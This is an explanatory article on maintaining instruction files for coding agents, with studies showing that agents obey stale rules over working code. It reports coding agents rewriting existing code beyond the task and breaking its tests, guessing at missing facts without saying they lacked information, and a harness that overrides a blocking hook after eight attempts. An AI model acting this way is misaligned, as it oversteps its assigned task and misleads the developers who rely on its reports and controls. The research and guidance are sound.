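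An instruction file that nobody has edited may still be correct. In *Context Rot in AI-Assisted Software Development*, Treude and Baltes (2026) looked for files that had become incorrect. They used an existing tool to extract the names of functions, files and other code elements from the instruction files of 356 public repositories. The tool then searched each project's code for those names, both as it was when the instruction file was first committed and as it was at the time of the study. A name counted as stale if it was in the code at first and had since disappeared. The study found at least one stale name in 82 repositories (23.0%). For example, the `AGENTS.md` in mistral.rs still mentioned a conversion script that was no longer there.

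Only 230 of 18,048 references (1.3%) were stale, and the typical affected repository had just one. When one of the researchers checked 50 of the flagged names by hand, 32 were genuinely stale, 12 were false alarms and six were unclear. False alarms inflate the 23.0%, but the method also misses names that developers added in later edits, which lowers it. Nor can the method catch a wrong line that names nothing in the code. If the online shop began storing prices as decimals, line 5 of its file would be wrong, but the tool would have no name to look up.

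Busy projects have the same problem for shorter periods. Xu and Wu found that after the database company Supabase moved its dashboard to version 19 of React, a library for building web pages, a skill file listed the version as 18 for another 13 days. In OpenAI's repository for Codex CLI, a requirement that agents update a document stayed in an `AGENTS.md` file for 24 days after someone had deleted the document.

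### What agents do with an outdated line

Mohammadi, Klein and colleagues (2026), in *The Working Set of a Coding Agent*, first showed that agents follow a written rule even when the project's code contradicts it. They wrote a style guide with ten rules and a set of modules that broke either four or all ten of them, then had agents add a series of small features. In 39 trials, with four combinations of model and tool, the agents followed the guide on every contested point. They did so even in some trials where the guide required a worse practice than the existing code used, for instance dividing money into fractions although the modules used whole cents.

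The researchers then compared a correct guide, no guide and an outdated guide, with ten trials of each:

| What the agent had | Choices written the better way |
|---|---|
| A guide that agreed with the code | 100% |
| No guide, only code that showed the better way | 33% |
| A guide that required the worse way | 0% |

An outdated guide was worse than none. Even when surrounded by good examples, agents copied the better form only a third of the time, and a correct guide raised this by 67 percentage points. When pruning a file, a convention that the agent could work out from the code may therefore still be worth keeping.

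The perfect scores may not carry over to `CLAUDE.md` or `AGENTS.md`. The guide was an ordinary document in the project, and the tasks told agents to reread it, which probably gave it extra weight.

Xu and Wu tested real instruction files by building 40 small Python projects in which all the code used one convention and the instruction file required another. Each project came with a feature request that required the agent to make four or five such choices. There were 16 kinds of choice, including whether to use `print()` or `logging` and how to store money. Each kind appeared in both directions, with the conventions in the code and the file swapped, so that a model's default could not decide the result. Claude Code with Claude Sonnet 5.5 and Codex CLI with GPT-6 Sol each built every feature twice under each of two conditions, for a total of 320 runs.

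In the first condition, with only the outdated file, 90.1% of the agents' choices followed the file and 4.2% followed the code. Claude Code named the conflict in 79 of 80 final replies, yet 86.2% of its choices in those runs still matched the file. One reply listed four working modules that "go against CLAUDE.md", as if the modules were at fault. Codex CLI mentioned the conflict in only two of 80 replies. The 20 Codex CLI rewrites described earlier removed a median of 198 lines from nine files, and 17 of them broke the original tests.

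There were two exceptions. On money and on configuration, Claude Code followed the file in fewer than half of its choices.

### One sentence that reversed the result

In the second condition, Xu and Wu added one sentence to the developer's personal instruction file. When documentation and code disagreed, the agent was to "follow the conventions used in the existing code" and list each inconsistency in its final reply.

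| | Claude Code, without | Claude Code, with | Codex CLI, without | Codex CLI, with |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Choices that matched the code | 7.5% | 94.4% | 0.8% | 88.3% |
| Runs that reported a conflict | 79 of 80 | 80 of 80 | 2 of 80 | 80 of 80 |
| Runs that rewrote existing code | 0 | 0 | 20 | 0 |
| Runs that passed all tests | 80 of 80 | 80 of 80 | 63 of 80 | 80 of 80 |

Across both agents, the share of choices that matched the code rose from 4.2% to 91.4%, a gain of 87 points with a margin of error of about four points. The sentence contains two requests, which the experiment did not test separately. The request to report conflicts can hardly explain the change in Claude Code, which already reported them without it, but it might have contributed to the change in Codex CLI.

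The study covers only small Python projects, unattended runs and two agents. More importantly, Xu and Wu always treated the file as the outdated source, but in some projects the code could be outdated instead. Suppose the shop has just decided to replace `print()` with `logging` and has corrected its instruction file first. Most of the code still uses `print()`, so an agent with the extra sentence would probably write more of it. A team in the middle of such a change could say so in the file: "We are moving to `logging`. Use it in new code even where the code around it uses `print()`." That line should resolve the conflict, but nobody has tested it against the extra sentence. Anthropic also warns that when a personal rule and a project rule conflict, Claude may follow either one.

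Agents obey line 4 of the shop's file, and the code gets worse as a result. This failure differs from superstition, where the line has no effect.

The extra sentence also shows that a single line can have a very large effect, far larger than any of the wording tricks seem to have on current models. It probably works because it settles a decision the agent faced in every task. A team could see an effect this large in a handful of runs.

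### Four questions for each line

The evidence supports asking these questions about a line, in this order:

1. **Is it true, and does the team still want it?** If not, correct or delete it now. This needs no test, since an agent that obeys the line will do the wrong thing.
2. **Can a program check it or do it?** If so, move it into a linter (a program that checks code style), a test or a hook.
3. **Would the agent get it right without the line?** If so, delete the line and watch what happens.
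4. **Could two reviewers agree on whether the agent complied?** If so, keep the line. If not, reword it as a rule they could agree on, or delete it if nobody can think of one.

Whether an instruction is true is the first question because starting with the others could lead a team to preserve a mistake. Someone who started with the second question might write a linter rule that requires `print()`.

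The third question takes judgement, because few teams will test every line properly. The case for keeping a line is clearest when it states a fact that appears nowhere else in the project. Mohammadi and colleagues had models rewrite code for invented libraries. In 154 attempts without the libraries' rules, no model met any of the 12 requirements. With the rules and the old code in the prompt, 299 of 300 attempts met at least nine. The case is weakest for lines such as "You are a senior engineer", which have no known effect on correctness. For a line in between that is true and harmless, weighing expected benefit against drawbacks, as described earlier, often favours leaving it alone.

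Some lines pass all four questions but apply to only part of the project. Anthropic's *Steering Claude Code* recommends path-limited rules for these, such as a rule that developers may add new database migrations (scripts that change a database's structure) but never alter old ones.

### Checks that run every time

Dos Santos and colleagues examined 100 files and found that 62 contained rules a linter or similar tool already enforces, such as how to order imports. They call this a "smell", a sign of a possible problem. They took the idea from articles by practitioners, so the count shows that duplication is common but not that it is harmful. These lines are still among the safest to delete, since the tool will catch the mistake either way.

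Hooks, scripts that run at fixed points regardless of what the model generates, can replace other instructions. In Claude Code, one type runs before each tool call and can block it, so it could prevent any edit to `generated/`. Another runs when the agent tries to finish. It could run `make test-fast` and send the agent back to work until the tests pass.

None of the experiments described so far compared a hook with the written instruction it would replace, so the case for hooks rests on how they work. Hooks also have gaps. According to Anthropic, Claude Code overrides a hook that has blocked the agent from finishing eight times in a row. A hook that watches only the file-editing tool would miss a shell command that writes to the same folder. For important rules, the team can add a second check on the server that tests every change before it is merged, including changes made by other agents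 and by people.

When the hook refuses an action, it can also return a message such as "Edit the template and rebuild," so the agent gets the next step when it needs it. Xu and Wu cite their own earlier work, in which agents carried out steps suggested in a tool's error message.

Rules that depend on judgement have to stay as written instructions. OpenAI makes the same distinction and gives an example from its Codex project. One of the project's notifications is classed as experimental, so a reviewer might think it safe to rename, but another OpenAI product depends on the name. The team recorded this in `AGENTS.md`. A test could protect that name, but an agent needs the written reason to judge other cases.

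### How to delete a line safely

Before deleting a line, a developer should write down what would go wrong without it and how the team would notice. The developer should then delete the line in its own commit, with that note as the message, so anyone can find the reason and restore the line with one command.

Only sessions in which the line would have applied count as evidence. If a mistake doesn't appear in n such sessions, its true rate could still be as high as about 3/n. After 30 sessions without the mistake, the agent might still make it one time in ten. Watching is therefore good enough for mistakes that are frequent or easy to fix. If a mistake could empty a database, the team should set up a block against it before changing or deleting the line.

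After deleting a fact from the instructions, the team should check the agent's changes for guesses, because the agent may not report that it lacks information. When Mohammadi and colleagues removed facts that a task required, Claude Code with an Opus model said it was blocked in all eight trials. Codex CLI with GPT-5 never did, and produced wrong code each time.

If the mistake appears once after the line is deleted, the line might not have prevented it. Anthropic and OpenAI both suggest adding an instruction when a mistake happens a second time, which is also a sensible point to restore a deleted one.

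Deleting a vague line produces no particular symptom to watch for, so the team might as well delete all the vague lines together. Most deletions will probably go unnoticed, as 11 of 18 did in the small removal test by Zhang and colleagues.

### When to review the file

The best time to correct a line is in the commit that makes it wrong. A developer who replaces `print()` with `logging` has the old convention in mind and can search the instruction file for it. Treude and Baltes recommend reviewing the files whenever a change renames or deletes something, and their check for missing names can run automatically on each change.

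Anthropic also suggests a quick read every quarter to remove anything stale, "since outdated instructions are worse than none". Mohammadi and colleagues' results support that claim. In the open-source project verl-omni, each addition to the agent documents should instead prompt a look at the text around it. Before contributors add a line to `AGENTS.md`, they also have to verify that agents don't already do what it asks. This is a good habit for files that otherwise only get longer. According to Ghimire and Damian, developers in one survey said they usually corrected an agent's errors by adding another prohibition.

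*Engineering Reliable Coding Agents* (2026) recommends that an instruction file have an owner and that each rule be traceable to an observed failure or a measured result. Its author once found 35 rules in a file whose heading listed 29. In `CLAUDE.md`, a team can record a rule's origin in an HTML comment, which Claude Code removes before the text reaches the model. A useful comment would give the date, the failure and the model in use.

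The name of the model matters because a new model is a reason to review only some lines. "Store amounts of money as whole cents" is a fact about the shop and holds for any model. Emphatic warnings, reminders to keep going and "Think step by step" were often responses to a particular model's weaknesses, so the team should try a few ordinary tasks without them. Claude Code's `/doctor prompt-audit` command looks for instructions written for older models, references to missing files, and contradictions. It proposes edits and makes them only if the developer agrees. The findings are a model's judgement, so someone who knows the project should read them before accepting any edits.

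After a correction, it is worth checking that the agent loads the corrected file. Claude Code originally needed an import to use `AGENTS.md`. Newer versions load it directly, but by default only if there is no `CLAUDE.md` in the same folder or any folder above it. A forgotten `CLAUDE.md` can therefore prevent a revised `AGENTS.md` from loading in any session.

### The shop's file after a review

| Line | Decision | Reason |
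|---|---|---|
| 1. Senior Python engineer | Delete | No known gain in correctness |
| 2. Handlers in `src/api/handlers/` | Delete and watch | A folder listing shows it |
| 3. Run `make test-fast` | Keep, and add a hook | The warning about `pytest` saves a failed run, and the hook catches omissions |
| 4. Use `print()` | Correct today | It is false, and agents obey it |
| 5. Money as whole cents | Keep, with a reason | Mistakes are expensive and easy to overlook |
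| 6. Clean, maintainable code | Delete | Reviewers could not agree on whether the agent complied |
| 7. Never edit `generated/` | Enforce with a hook, and reword | The rule has no exceptions, and the agent needs to know what to do instead |
| 8. Think step by step | Delete | Current reasoning models do this anyway |

Deleting line 2 is a close call. Anthropic's documentation uses almost the same sentence as an example of a well-written instruction, but the same page later describes a checkup that proposes cutting folder layouts because Claude can work them out. If the agent starts putting handlers in the wrong place, the line should go back in.

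Replacing line 4 with the correct convention is safer than deleting it and letting the agent learn from the code, because agents seldom copied good code without a guide. A linter that rejects `print()` would be safer still, and the team could then delete the line. Line 6 might deserve a replacement if reviewers keep making the same complaint. If they complain that functions are too long, for example, a linter can set a limit.

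Until the linter is in place, the shop's file would have four lines:

```
- Run `make test-fast` before you finish. Plain `pytest` needs a database.
- Use `logging` for progress messages.
- Store amounts of money as whole cents, because fractions cause rounding errors.
- To change anything in generated/, edit its template and rebuild. Each build
  overwrites the folder.
```
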